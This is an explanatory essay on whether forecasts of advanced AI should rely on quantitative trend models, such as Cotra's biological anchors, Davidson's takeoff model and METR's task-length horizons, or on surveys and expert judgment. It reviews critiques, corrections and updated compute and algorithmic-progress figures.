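# Should forecasts of advanced AI rely on quantitative trend models or on expert opinion?

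## What is being forecast, and the two ways of forecasting it

AI forecasting means estimating when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, usually the level at which it can do most of the work that people do. The forecast is normally an *AI timeline*, a probability distribution over the date. People tend to quote only its median, the year by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will have reached that level, which leaves out how likely earlier and later dates are. Someone whose median is 2050 may still see a one-in-ten chance of it happening within five years, and that chance may matter more than the median for deciding what to do now.

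Forecasters use two main methods to estimate when advanced AI will arrive. Some build a quantitative model, for example by working out how much computing power a human-level system would need and projecting when someone could afford it. Others collect opinions from AI researchers, from people with good records in forecasting contests, or from the users of prediction websites. The two methods have often produced different dates, and people disagree about which deserves more trust.

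### A date for what?

Forecasts are only comparable if they concern the same event, and often they don't. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Definitions vary so much that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, mostly avoids the term, which she thinks confuses more than it clarifies. *Transformative AI* is AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the industrial revolution, a definition that specifies the size of the effect but not what the system is like.

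The term *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) comes from surveys by the research group AI Impacts. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) define it in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* as the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They tell respondents to consider whether this is feasible and ignore whether anyone adopts it.

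These events can come years apart. An AI might transform the economy without being general, as Grace and colleagues point out. A laboratory might also build AGI well before much changed outside it. *My AI Opinions*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a 25% chance that this delay is shorter than three years and a 50% chance that it is shorter than ten. So two people who agree about the technology could give dates a decade apart if they are forecasting different events. Even a change in the wording of a question can shift the date. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the 50% date was 2047 when the question was about all tasks and 2116 when it was about all occupations.

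### Calculating a date and asking for one

Grace and colleagues call a forecast *model-based* if an explicit model calculates the timeline. A *judgment-based* forecast reports what experts believe, whether or not they used a model to form those beliefs. To compare the two, they drew on Wynroe, Atkinson and Sevilla (2023), *Literature review of transformative artificial intelligence timelines*, which the research institute Epoch AI published. The table shows the main medians and each forecast's probability of the event by 2050.

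| Kind | Forecast | Event | Median year | Chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Biological anchors | Transformative AI | 2052 | 47% |
| Model | Whole brain emulation | Simulation of a human brain | 2064 | 25% |
| Model | Semi-informative priors | Transformative AI | after 2100 | 11% |
| Model | Phase transitions | Next jump in economic growth, with AI as its cause | after 2100 | 8% |
| Model | Insight-based | Transformative or general AI | after 3000 | 8% |
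| Judgment | Metaculus (October 2022) | AGI | 2039 | 63% |
| Judgment | Samotsvety | AI that passes a hard Turing test | 2043 | 60% |
| Judgment | AI Impacts survey (2022) | HLMI | 2060 | 40% |

(Epoch AI has 2059 for the survey; Grace and colleagues, who ran it, report 2060. Some of the percentages are Epoch AI's interpolations.)

The models use very different inputs. Biological anchors, by Ajeya Cotra, uses the human brain to estimate how much computation advanced AI will require. The whole brain emulation model estimates when the last of four requirements will be met: hardware, funding, scanning technology and neuroscience. The insight-based model counts major discoveries since 1945, assumes they will continue at a steady rate, and requires a guess about what fraction of the necessary discoveries researchers have already made. Semi-informative priors, by Tom Davidson, starts from how long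 and how hard people have tried to build such AI without success.

Two sources of forecasts based on judgment are Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, and Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with strong contest records. Eight Samotsvety members forecast when a machine would be able to pass for a person in the top 5% of ability who has expert advisers on hand, under questioning designed to expose the machine.

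The models' forecasts varied far more than those of these groups of people. The judgment medians in the table span 21 years, while the models' medians run from 2052 to past 3000. Epoch AI asked eight of its staff how much they trusted each model, and the weight they gave to biological anchors ranged from 14% to 83%. Averaging the models with the staff's weights gave a median of 2089, compared with 2045 for the judgments. Different weights or a different averaging method could move the 2089 figure by decades.

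The agreement among people is not a sign of accuracy, though. The medians don't show how widely people within each group disagree, and Grace and colleagues note that on many questions their respondents' answers were so far apart that only a limited number could be near the truth. The judgments also aren't independent of the models. Epoch AI's judgment category includes Cotra's personal forecast, with a median of 2040, which she derived from her biological anchors model with revised inputs. Samotsvety's forecasters moved their dates earlier in a revision, largely because they had shifted towards models built on current AI progress. Epoch AI suspects that most of the judgments lean towards such models, which would explain why they are closer to biological anchors than to the other models.

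The models' disagreement also counts against them less than it seems to. Davidson deliberately left out most of what is known about present-day systems to see what the field's history alone would imply, so it is unsurprising that Cotra, who used that information, got an earlier date. Readers can at least find the step where the two models diverge, which is rarely possible with two people's hunches.

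### Why Open Philanthropy wanted models

That traceability was much of the appeal for Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that produced the reports on biological anchors and semi-informative priors. Holden Karnofsky, then its co-chief executive, described the origins of the reports in *AI Timelines* (2021). He and some colleagues suspected that AI could make this the most important century in history, and they wanted to find out whether the idea had a fatal flaw. They first talked to AI researchers and economists, but this helped little because Karnofsky and his colleagues could not state their case precisely enough for anyone to refute it. So they wrote the arguments out as technical reports, published them, and commissioned reviews from outside specialists, with machine learning researchers reviewing biological anchors and economists reviewing a report on explosive growth.

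Karnofsky also argued against relying only on AI researchers, because they did not seem to have thought very hard about the question and because building AI systems is different from forecasting them. He compared it to asking solar energy or oil companies to forecast climate change, when they know only part of the subject. The question also draws on neuroscience, economic history and the philosophy of probability, so no single job or credential makes someone an expert in it.

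The case is good but limited. Peer review can find errors in a report's steps, but it can't show that the forecast is right, and some of the reviewers disagreed with the reports on significant points. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, an outside check, judged that credible experts had reviewed all but two of the reports and that the overall probabilities were reasonable in light of them. But after several years of modelling, the final step was still Karnofsky's own judgment. He weighed the reports and arrived at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. These figures are close to the roughly 20%, 50% and 70% that, by his account, the existing survey of AI researchers implied for the same years.

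Grace and colleagues concede that the researchers they surveyed are experts in AI and not in forecasting, and that subject-matter experts have often forecast poorly. They survey them anyway because researchers know the technology and have watched it develop, and because the average of many noisy guesses can be fairly accurate. They recommend using surveys alongside trends, economic models and professional forecasters.

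### The record that made experts look bad

Some of the distrust of experts goes back to *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012). The paper's theoretical and empirical halves have not held up equally well.

The theory comes from psychologists' work on when expertise can be trusted. Experts do well on repetitive tasks, on problems they can break into parts, and above all on tasks where they soon learn whether they were right. Someone who predicts that AGI will arrive in thirty years gets no quick feedback. Armstrong and Sotala added that when experts do badly, a simple formula often does better, even one built from the experts' own criteria. A follow-up by Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, examined five well-known cases and again included among its lessons that models outperform expert judgment.

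This supports the models less than it seems to, because formulas have mostly beaten experts in fields like medical diagnosis, which have many past cases with known outcomes. There are no past arrivals of AGI to test a formula against. Armstrong and Sotala themselves warned that trend arguments depend on AI coming from "grind", meaning steady work and money, whose results people predict quite well. If AI needs new insights instead, trends in computing power can't show when those insights will come. They complained that forecasters who extrapolated computer speed often failed to address this problem.

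For the empirical half of their paper, Armstrong and Sotala used 95 timeline predictions published from the 1950s onwards and reduced each to a single date. Predictions of AI in 15 to 25 years were the most common. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 (34%) fell between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 others (39%). Fifteen predictions had already failed, and their spread was much the same. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expert predictions were indistinguishable from those of amateurs and from those that had already failed. They rejected the claim that experts predict AI just in time to save themselves from death, because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the predictor's expected lifespan.

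The comparison with amateurs was a mistake. Grace (2016) noticed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the spreadsheet had no column recording who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction rested on "expert authority" rather than on a model or an argument. As a result, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was an error, and MIRI, the institute that released the paper, now notes it in *Revisions*, its list of corrections.

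Armstrong then repeated the count by occupation. The share of predictions that fell 10 to 25 years ahead was 54% among researchers working specifically on AGI, 47% among futurists, 27% among other AI researchers and 13% among everyone else. Armstrong still saw a preference for that range in every group except the last.

AI Impacts also cleaned the data, removing duplicates, survey summaries and entries gathered in a biased way, which left 65 predictions. Among predictions made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers, according to AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. The samples were only 13 and 16, so the exact size of the gap is unreliable, but its direction is plausible because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it. Surveys also tended to produce dates about a decade later than public statements by similar people,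 which suggests that people who expect AI sooner are more likely to make their predictions public.

The comparison with failed predictions had a subtler fault, which AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains. Suppose that in 1990 one person predicted AI in ten years and another in thirty. By 2010 only the first prediction had failed. A list of failed predictions will therefore contain too many short ones, however good the forecasters are, so its resemblance to the full list doesn't show whether newer predictions share the old errors. When AI Impacts directly compared predictions from before and after 2000, it did find that forecasters in both periods expected AI similarly far in the future. This counts somewhat against the forecasters, who should have learned something in between.

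We still have a sound reason to expect experts to be poor at this kind of forecasting, but much weaker evidence that they were no better than amateurs.

### The outside view

People who distrust both experts and detailed models often appeal to the *outside view*. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Inside vs. outside view* describes this as predicting from how similar cases turned out, whereas the *inside view* means predicting from the details of the case itself. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo drew the distinction in 1993. To estimate how long a team will need to write a school curriculum, one can study the team and its plan (the inside view) or look up how long other teams took (the outside view). The set of similar cases is called the *reference class*.

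The method gained prestige from the Good Judgment Project, whose forecasters took part in a tournament run by IARPA, an American intelligence research agency. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) reviews the project's results. At the time, Daniel Kokotajlo urged people to use the outside view far more than came naturally, but two years later he wanted them to stop using the phrase "outside view".

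*Taboo “Outside View”* (Kokotajlo, 2021) argued that people had come to use “outside view” for a jumble of methods: extending a trend, deferring to a survey, averaging several approaches, adjusting for a suspected bias, or just feeling that a claim sounded too strange to be true. Kokotajlo guessed that only a fifth of uses involved a reference class. The evidence from psychology and the tournaments was about reference classes, but people were using it to justify the other methods too. Cotra's biological anchors model is on both of his lists, one of things people call the outside view and one of things they call the inside view. He did not object to most of the methods, but he wanted people to name the one they were using, so that others could ask which reference class they had chosen and why.

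The best replies to the post came in later reviews on the forum LessWrong. One reviewer argued that people also misuse "truth" and "entropy", yet nobody proposes giving up those words, and that asking speakers what they mean would be enough. Another kept the two terms to distinguish outside reasoning, which looks for patterns, from inside reasoning, which looks for mechanisms. That difference does seem real, and neither label needs to imply that its method has more scientific support. Kokotajlo called the milder advice sensible but still recommended giving up the terms, saying that the disagreement was about what happens in actual conversations. The replies don't refute his narrower point about authority, since neither reviewer claimed that the tournament evidence supports everything on the list.

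Even with a genuine reference class, a forecast depends heavily on the forecaster's choices. In his work on semi-informative priors, Davidson treats AI as a long-running research effort that has not yet succeeded. He starts from Laplace's rule of succession, under which the chance that the next attempt succeeds after *n* failures and no successes is 1/(*n* + 2). If each year after the field's founding in 1956 counts as an attempt, there had been 64 failures by the end of 2020. The chance of sixteen more in a row is 65/81, which leaves about a 20% chance of success by 2036. But the same rule implies that the field had a 50% chance of succeeding in its first year, which is absurd. Davidson used a more sensible starting value, allowed for the growth in researchers and computing power, and got central estimates of 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100.

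Treating AI as an episode in economic history instead can make the forecast date much earlier. David Roodman's *Human Trajectory* model extrapolates the long acceleration of the world economy and, as Karnofsky reports, implies growth of more than 30% a year by some time between 2043 and 2065. The phase transitions model also uses economic history, but it estimates the wait for the next jump to a faster mode of production from the few that have already happened. It puts the chance of advanced AI by 2100 at only 21%. As Epoch AI observes, that figure depends on an estimate of the chance that AI will cause the next jump, and there is no reference class for that estimate.

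## Models that project computing power toward human-level AI

The biological anchors model estimates the cost of the computing power needed for transformative AI, so it doesn't require a search for a reference class. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, treated computing power as the main obstacle, and in 2020 she estimated when somebody could afford enough of it. She measured it in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a computer. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of that year, took about 10²³ FLOP.

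### How much computation, by six different routes

According to Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms, and then when a project could afford it. She based the first estimate on the human brain because it is the only proof that general intelligence is possible. But it isn't obvious what counts as the computation that "trained" a brain, and she ended up with six answers.

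Three of them start from how fast the brain computes. Joe Carlsmith, also at Open Philanthropy, had put this at 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP a second. Cotra took a middle value of 10¹⁵ and multiplied it by ten because she thought engineered systems are somewhat less efficient than evolved ones. A neural network running at that speed would have about 10¹⁵ parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. She estimated that training it would take about *H* × 10³⁰ FLOP, based on how training compute had grown with the size of earlier networks.

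Here *H* is the *horizon length*, roughly how many seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the system has made it better or worse. The horizon length is about a second for playing a slot machine and could be ten years for starting a company. Nobody knew which length was relevant, so Cotra used three ranges. The table gives Epoch AI's medians and the weights from Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022), a review on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

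| Anchor | Basis | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | *H* up to about 17 minutes | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | *H* up to about 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | *H* up to about 32 years | 10³⁷ | 15% |
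| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

(Epoch AI has the short- and long-horizon weights the other way round.) Cotra assigned the remaining 10% to the possibility that all six estimates are too low.

Some of Cotra's anchors are strange. For the evolution anchor, she multiplied 10¹⁶ seconds by about 10²⁰ animals alive at a time and 10⁵ FLOP a second for each, which assumes that every animal does only as much computation as a nematode worm. The raw figure for a human lifetime is 10²⁴ FLOP, about ten times what was used to train GPT-3. If that were enough, AI developers should already have been close to success, so she adjusted the figure far upwards and gave it little weight.

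### When somebody could pay for it

For the second estimate, Cotra assumed that algorithmic progress would halve the computation needed every two to three years, and that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years. She expected the largest training run to cost $1 billion in 2025 and spending to double every two years after that, up to a ceiling of 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. Together, these trends imply that *effective compute*, the computation used in training multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, grows about 2.5-fold a year after 2025.

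The model's median forecast for transformative AI was 2052, with a 10% chance by 2031 and about a 78% chance by 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. Some later texts give the median as 2053, but Epoch AI and Alexander's 2022 review both give 2052.

In a simplified version of the model, the forecast date depends heavily on the growth rate of effective compute. Suppose that transformative AI needs 10³⁵ FLOP, which is 12 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more than GPT-3 took. If effective compute grows by a factor *g* each year, the gap closes in 12 / log₁₀ *g* years. That is about 22 years (2042) at 3.6-fold growth and about 12 years (2032) at 10.7-fold growth. Roughly tripling the growth factor therefore brings the date forward by about ten years, whereas raising the requirement a thousandfold delays it by only about five years at the lower rate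 and three at the higher. This version assumes constant growth and a single known requirement, whereas Cotra used a wide distribution of requirements and expected growth to slow as spending neared its ceiling and chips stopped getting cheaper.

The blogger Nostalgebraist made a related objection, that such an elaborate model might depend on just one or two inputs. The objection focused mainly on Moore's law, the long-run fall in the price of computing, because if that continues for long enough, even an absurdly large computing requirement becomes affordable. Nostalgebraist added briefly that the forecast of algorithmic progress had little evidence behind it. Cotra had already admitted this: "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends." She had relied mainly on one paper about image recognition.

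Alexander's own test in 2022 hid how much the forecast depended on algorithmic progress, because he changed several assumptions at once. He changed the weights, cut the spending ceiling to a tenth, slowed economic growth and the fall in chip prices, and sped up algorithmic progress. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065, because the faster algorithms partly offset the delay from lower spending and slower hardware progress.

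### Yudkowsky's critique

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, thought the whole approach was unsound. His dialogue *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) opens with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 put the brain's computation at 10¹³ operations a second and projected that supercomputers would be that fast by 2010. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow. Yudkowsky argued that the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they need given what they know, but Moravec had a graph only for available computing power.

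One can reply that Moravec overlooked training, which takes far more computation than running the finished system, and that Cotra included it. Yudkowsky thought that including training did not fix the underlying mistake. A brain consumes about 20 watts, but nobody would predict when AGI will arrive from when engineers could first supply 20 watts, because we know machines and brains use energy differently. He expected them to use computation just as differently.

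Yudkowsky also expected new methods to make the estimate obsolete. If better algorithms only reduce the computation needed, then old algorithms with enough extra computing power should match new ones. He calculated that, on Cotra's assumptions, researchers could reproduce any AI result of 2021 with the techniques of 2006 and about fifty times the computing power, which he did not believe.

Alexander's 2022 review includes a partial answer, based on chess, from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had helped Cotra with the report. With modern algorithms, a team could have won the 1995 computer championship using about 50 times less computation than the winner did, and with modern hardware it could have spent over 1,000 times less on computing. At that level of play, hardware seems to have mattered more. For matching the play of 2015, algorithms matter far more, because the old programs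 can't reach that level on any realistic amount of hardware. The rate of algorithmic progress therefore depends on the level of performance at which one measures it.

Yudkowsky's last argument was that people sometimes foresee an invention but almost never get its timing right until about two years beforehand, and often not even then. For example, people foresaw nuclear weapons and aeroplanes, but not that they would arrive in 1945 and 1903 respectively. He also cited Platt's law, a half-joking rule that every forecast puts strong AI thirty years away, which is about as far away as Cotra had put it.

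### Karnofsky's reply

In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), Karnofsky argued that most of the critique attacked assumptions Cotra had not made. Cotra argued that by the time developers can afford to build transformative AI by training one gigantic model with present methods, somebody will probably have done so or found a cheaper way. The date when this method becomes affordable is therefore a soft upper bound, and she did not claim that developers would actually use it. She thought the model overestimated the chances of transformative AI in the next few years, when a shortage of data or slow regulatory approval could delay it, and underestimated them in the long run. She assumed that these errors roughly cancel and treated the result as a central estimate.

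Karnofsky used the model to rule out extreme views. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he reasoned that even enormous training runs should be affordable by 2060. He could therefore understand estimates between 25% and 75% for the chance of transformative AI by then, but not estimates outside that range. For 2036, his limits were 10% and 50%. He conceded that the model leaves out factors that are almost certain to matter, whereas a climate model tries to include every major factor.

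Kokotajlo had used the same comparison to praise Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), writing that her framework was to AI forecasting what climate models are to climate forecasting. He thought people should put their own inputs into it instead of averaging its output with other forecasts. For example, someone who thinks data is the bottleneck could raise the requirement and have it fall at the rate that data collection improves. Cotra had warned in the same post that her own numbers were "very much in flux".

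The bounding argument answers the objection that Cotra assumed a single route to AI. But it still depends on the brute-force route working, which Yudkowsky also doubted. He suspected that a scaled-up GPT model would stop improving at about the level he expected of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. If so, being able to afford a bigger model would not set a latest date for AI's arrival. Karnofsky thought that something close to the GPT design was a strong contender. Even if he was right, an upper bound on the date can't show how much earlier AI might arrive.

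### Adding AI that speeds up AI research

Cotra's model does not account for AI speeding up its own development. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy added this effect by including the work that less capable systems could do before AGI. Davidson estimated that training AGI with 2022 algorithms would take 10³⁶ FLOP, in line with Cotra's estimates. His best guess was that training an AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, would take 10,000 times less computation. He based this on evidence such as how animal behaviour changes with brain size.

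Between those two points, AI takes over a growing share of tasks, including the research that produces better chips and algorithms. These improvements make the next system more capable, so it takes over more of the research. Investment also surges once companies see how much AI could earn. Davidson simulated this with a model from growth economics in which progress depends on the labour, money and computation put into research. He wrote in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023) that counting the work of AI systems that fall short of AGI shortens timelines. The median forecast was about 2043. According to Alexander's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, AI takes about three years to go from doing 20% of jobs to doing all of them.

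Trent Kannegieter, in a review that Davidson encouraged him to publish, gave five arguments for later dates. The model's structure also has some weak points. It assumes that new AI systems are put to use immediately, with no delay for training or adoption. It counts an AI as able to do a task if firms could profitably adapt to it within a year, whether or not they have, so slow adoption would weaken the feedback. The gap between partial and full automation is also very uncertain. John Crox's *Takeoff speeds update* (2025) defends the model but accepts that going from 1% to 100% of tasks could take anywhere from ten to a trillion times the effective compute. Davidson assumed a million times.

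### What Epoch AI measured

Cotra and Davidson had little data on several of their trends. Epoch AI has since collected much more, tracking spending on training, the price-performance of chips, and the computation used to train individual models. For an ordinary language model, that computation is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. In the figures Crox used, each year spending on training rose about 2.5-fold and hardware became 35% to 60% more cost-effective, so the computation in the largest runs grew four- to fivefold.

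Algorithmic progress is harder to measure. Epoch AI compared language models from different years and estimated that the computation needed for the same performance fell threefold each year. To combine this with physical computation, its researchers define a gain in effective compute as the increase in scale that would have given the same performance without any innovation. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* uses the same definition. The threefold figure is less certain than the hardware figures because it is based on limited data and a mixture of tests, and it can't separate better algorithms from better training data.

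Data could also become a limit. Crox estimated that serious shortages of energy would begin at training runs of about 10²⁹ FLOP, and of data and chips at about 10³⁰. GPT-4 took roughly 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, several orders of magnitude less, and he expected most of these limits to matter only after 2030.

Predicting when human-level AI will arrive from trends in computing power also requires an estimate of how much computation it needs. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* bases this estimate on scaling laws, the regular patterns by which language models improve with more computation, rather than on the brain. Users can adjust the estimate and the projections for investment, hardware and algorithms, and the model calculates when the projections meet the requirement. It presents the result as what a well-informed extrapolation would give, not as its authors' overall view. Epoch AI has also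 built GATE, a model of the whole economy in which AI automation can lead to explosive growth, but the *Epoch Impact Report 2025* notes that GATE still needs to be calibrated against real data.

### Rerunning the models with better numbers

Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model. The yearly growth rates he compared were these:

| Yearly growth | Davidson's original inputs | Epoch AI's figures |
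|---|---|---|
| Physical computation in the largest training runs | about 1.9× | 4–5× |
| Algorithmic efficiency | about 1.3× | about 3× |
| Effective compute | about 2.5× | about 12× |

At these rates the 12-order gap of the earlier example would close in about 30 years and 11 years respectively.

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander draws on Crox's work and puts the two rates at 3.6 and 10.7. But he uses 3.6 both for the growth in effective compute that Cotra and Davidson expected and for Epoch AI's estimate of growth in physical computation alone. Crox's 2.5 is the better figure for the original forecast, and it also matches the product of Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025.

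Alexander attributes the error mainly to the estimates of algorithmic progress, which Cotra and Davidson put at about 30% a year, while Epoch AI's measurements imply 200%. In Cotra's source, the computation needed to match a 2012 image-recognition system halved every 16 months, or about 68% progress a year. She chose a lower rate because she expected progress to be harder on a transformative task than on a narrow benchmark. Alexander explains that later research found much faster progress on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching a 2012 system had become easy. Christiano had seen the same pattern in chess.

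Davidson's model, however, underestimated the growth of physical computation by about as large a factor as it underestimated algorithmic progress, according to Crox's figures. Alexander's diagnosis fits Cotra's forecast better, because she had foreseen the rapid rise in spending up to 2025.

He also reports that Davidson's model gives 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers, but Crox reached that date only after also lowering the computation required for AGI. The new growth rates alone moved the date from 2040, the result of the original online version, to late 2034. Crox then cut the required computation from 10³⁶ FLOP to 2 × 10³² by assuming that the AI systems of 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks and applying Davidson's estimate of the remaining gap. With both changes, the model gave late 2028. Allowing for slower growth and other values of the inputs, Crox's scenarios ran from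 2026 to 2035, with a mean of 2030.

The 2.5% share is Crox's judgment, which he admits is "hard to ground empirically". He had some evidence from tests and interviews with researchers, but nobody had measured the share directly. The forecast looks like a calculation from trends, but several years of its result depend on Crox's judgment of what current systems can do.

Hindsight is also a problem, because a model with this many inputs will usually have one that somebody can later correct to get the date people now expect. The match Alexander notes between 2030 and current opinion doesn't verify the date, since the same rapid progress that Crox fed into the model has also influenced that opinion. A similar correction made in 2022 by Marius Hobbhahn, later of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, is stronger evidence. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*,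 he reran Cotra's model with faster algorithmic progress, among other changes, and thought 2025 to 2040 the most likely period. Cotra's revised median of 2040 is also from 2022.

The predicted growth rate of effective compute has had a fairer test than the predicted date of human-level AI. *Situational Awareness* (2026), a scorecard of predictions made two years earlier, judged a forecast of tenfold annual growth to be on track in mid-2026, although individual models differed from the trend by up to a factor of three in either direction.

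### What has held up

Cotra was right about much that her critics doubted. Progress since 2020 has come largely from larger training runs, and the scaling laws have mostly held. In February 2026 Alexander found only one break in the trends since her report, around 2024, when developers began giving models more computation while they worked on an answer. He did not consider it a new paradigm. Yudkowsky's guess that GPT-style models would level off around GPT-4 looks wrong, although nobody has tested his exact claim because today's systems add so much further training.

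Yudkowsky has done better on timing, having expected AI sooner than Cotra's median. Most forecasters now agree with him, but mainly because existing methods improved so fast rather than because a new one replaced them. He had allowed for this, writing that if AGI came as early as 2025, it might come by a route some researchers already knew. This makes his prediction of earlier AI more robust but his reasons harder to test, since they would have fitted progress through either existing methods or a new one.

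His more general claim, that nobody can predict the date of a new invention far in advance, is still open because the event has not happened. Cotra's wide distribution should have accounted for some of that uncertainty. But, as Hobbhahn pointed out in 2022, she had entered the rates of algorithmic progress and hardware improvement as single values rather than ranges. Her model ended up giving less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those forecasters now consider most likely.

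## Projecting the length of tasks AI can do

Models based on computing power need an estimate of how much computation human-level AI requires, which nobody can observe in advance. Since 2025 many forecasters have instead extrapolated a measurable quantity, the length of the tasks AI systems can complete. The measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems.

### How METR measures a time horizon

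*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defined a model's *time horizon* as the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by the time a skilled person needs. The paper used 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, take a few seconds. Writing a program to convert data from one format to another takes about an hour, and rewriting a financial program to run much faster on graphics chips takes eight hours. Skilled professionals made more than 800 attempts, and METR averaged the times of the successful ones.

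Kwa and colleagues then ran 13 AI models on the same tasks. For each model they fitted a curve that relates its chance of success to the human time *t*:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *h* is the 50% horizon, since the formula gives one half when *t* equals *h*, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon, where the same curve crosses 80%, is *h* / 4^(1/β). In 2025 it was about a fifth of the 50% horizon.

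A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, though people often misread it as how long the AI works. The AI usually finishes much faster. Its chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

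In March 2025 the 50% horizon of the best models was about 50 minutes, and it had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was then doubling about every 3.6 months. If it had kept doubling every seven months, it would have been only about six hours by November 2026. The two measurements used different tasks, so the comparison is rough, but the 2025 trend was clearly too slow.

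The models did less well on tasks where success depends on judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated recent models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, and those from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". Nobody has yet fitted a trend to this kind of work, and Matt Putz of METR expects that to remain difficult.

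### From task lengths to dates

A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, or 6.2 times the 27-hour horizon. Reaching it would take 2.6 doublings, or about 9 months at the recent rate and 18 months at the old one. The best models would therefore reach a one-month horizon in the second half of 2027 or around the middle of 2028. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues extrapolated that this would happen between late 2028 and early 2031.

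But a one-month horizon on software tasks isn't AGI, so a forecaster has to decide what horizon would be enough. The table repeats the calculation for longer tasks and for 80% success, assuming the 80% horizon is still a fifth of the 50% horizon.

| Horizon required | Doublings needed | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One work month, 50% success | 2.6 | 9 months | 18 months |
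| One work year (2,000 hours), 50% success | 6.2 | 22 months | 43 months |
| One work year, 80% success | 8.5 | 31 months | 60 months |
| Three work years, 80% success | 10.1 | 36 months | 71 months |

The same measurement gives dates from 2027 to 2032, depending on two choices that the data don't settle.

The first is which stretch of the past to extrapolate. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, faced this choice in January 2026. The trend since 2019 implied a horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she raised her median to 24 hours because growth might have sped up, and that by March she thought even that was much too low.

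The faster rate has lasted since about 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, put it at tenfold a year, up from threefold. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on tasks with scored results) made up a sizeable share of spending on computation. Developers could expand this training very quickly only while it was a small part of their budgets. The slowdown hadn't appeared by November, since a doubling every 3.6 months is still tenfold a year.

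Some of the earlier speed-up may come from the choice of tasks. Fithian (2026), *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that each tenfold increase in human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes were almost no harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. A model could therefore go from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon with much less improvement than it needed to go from 30 minutes to five hours. This is a reason to distrust growth rates from the period when the best models were crossing that range, though it matters less for horizons of many hours.

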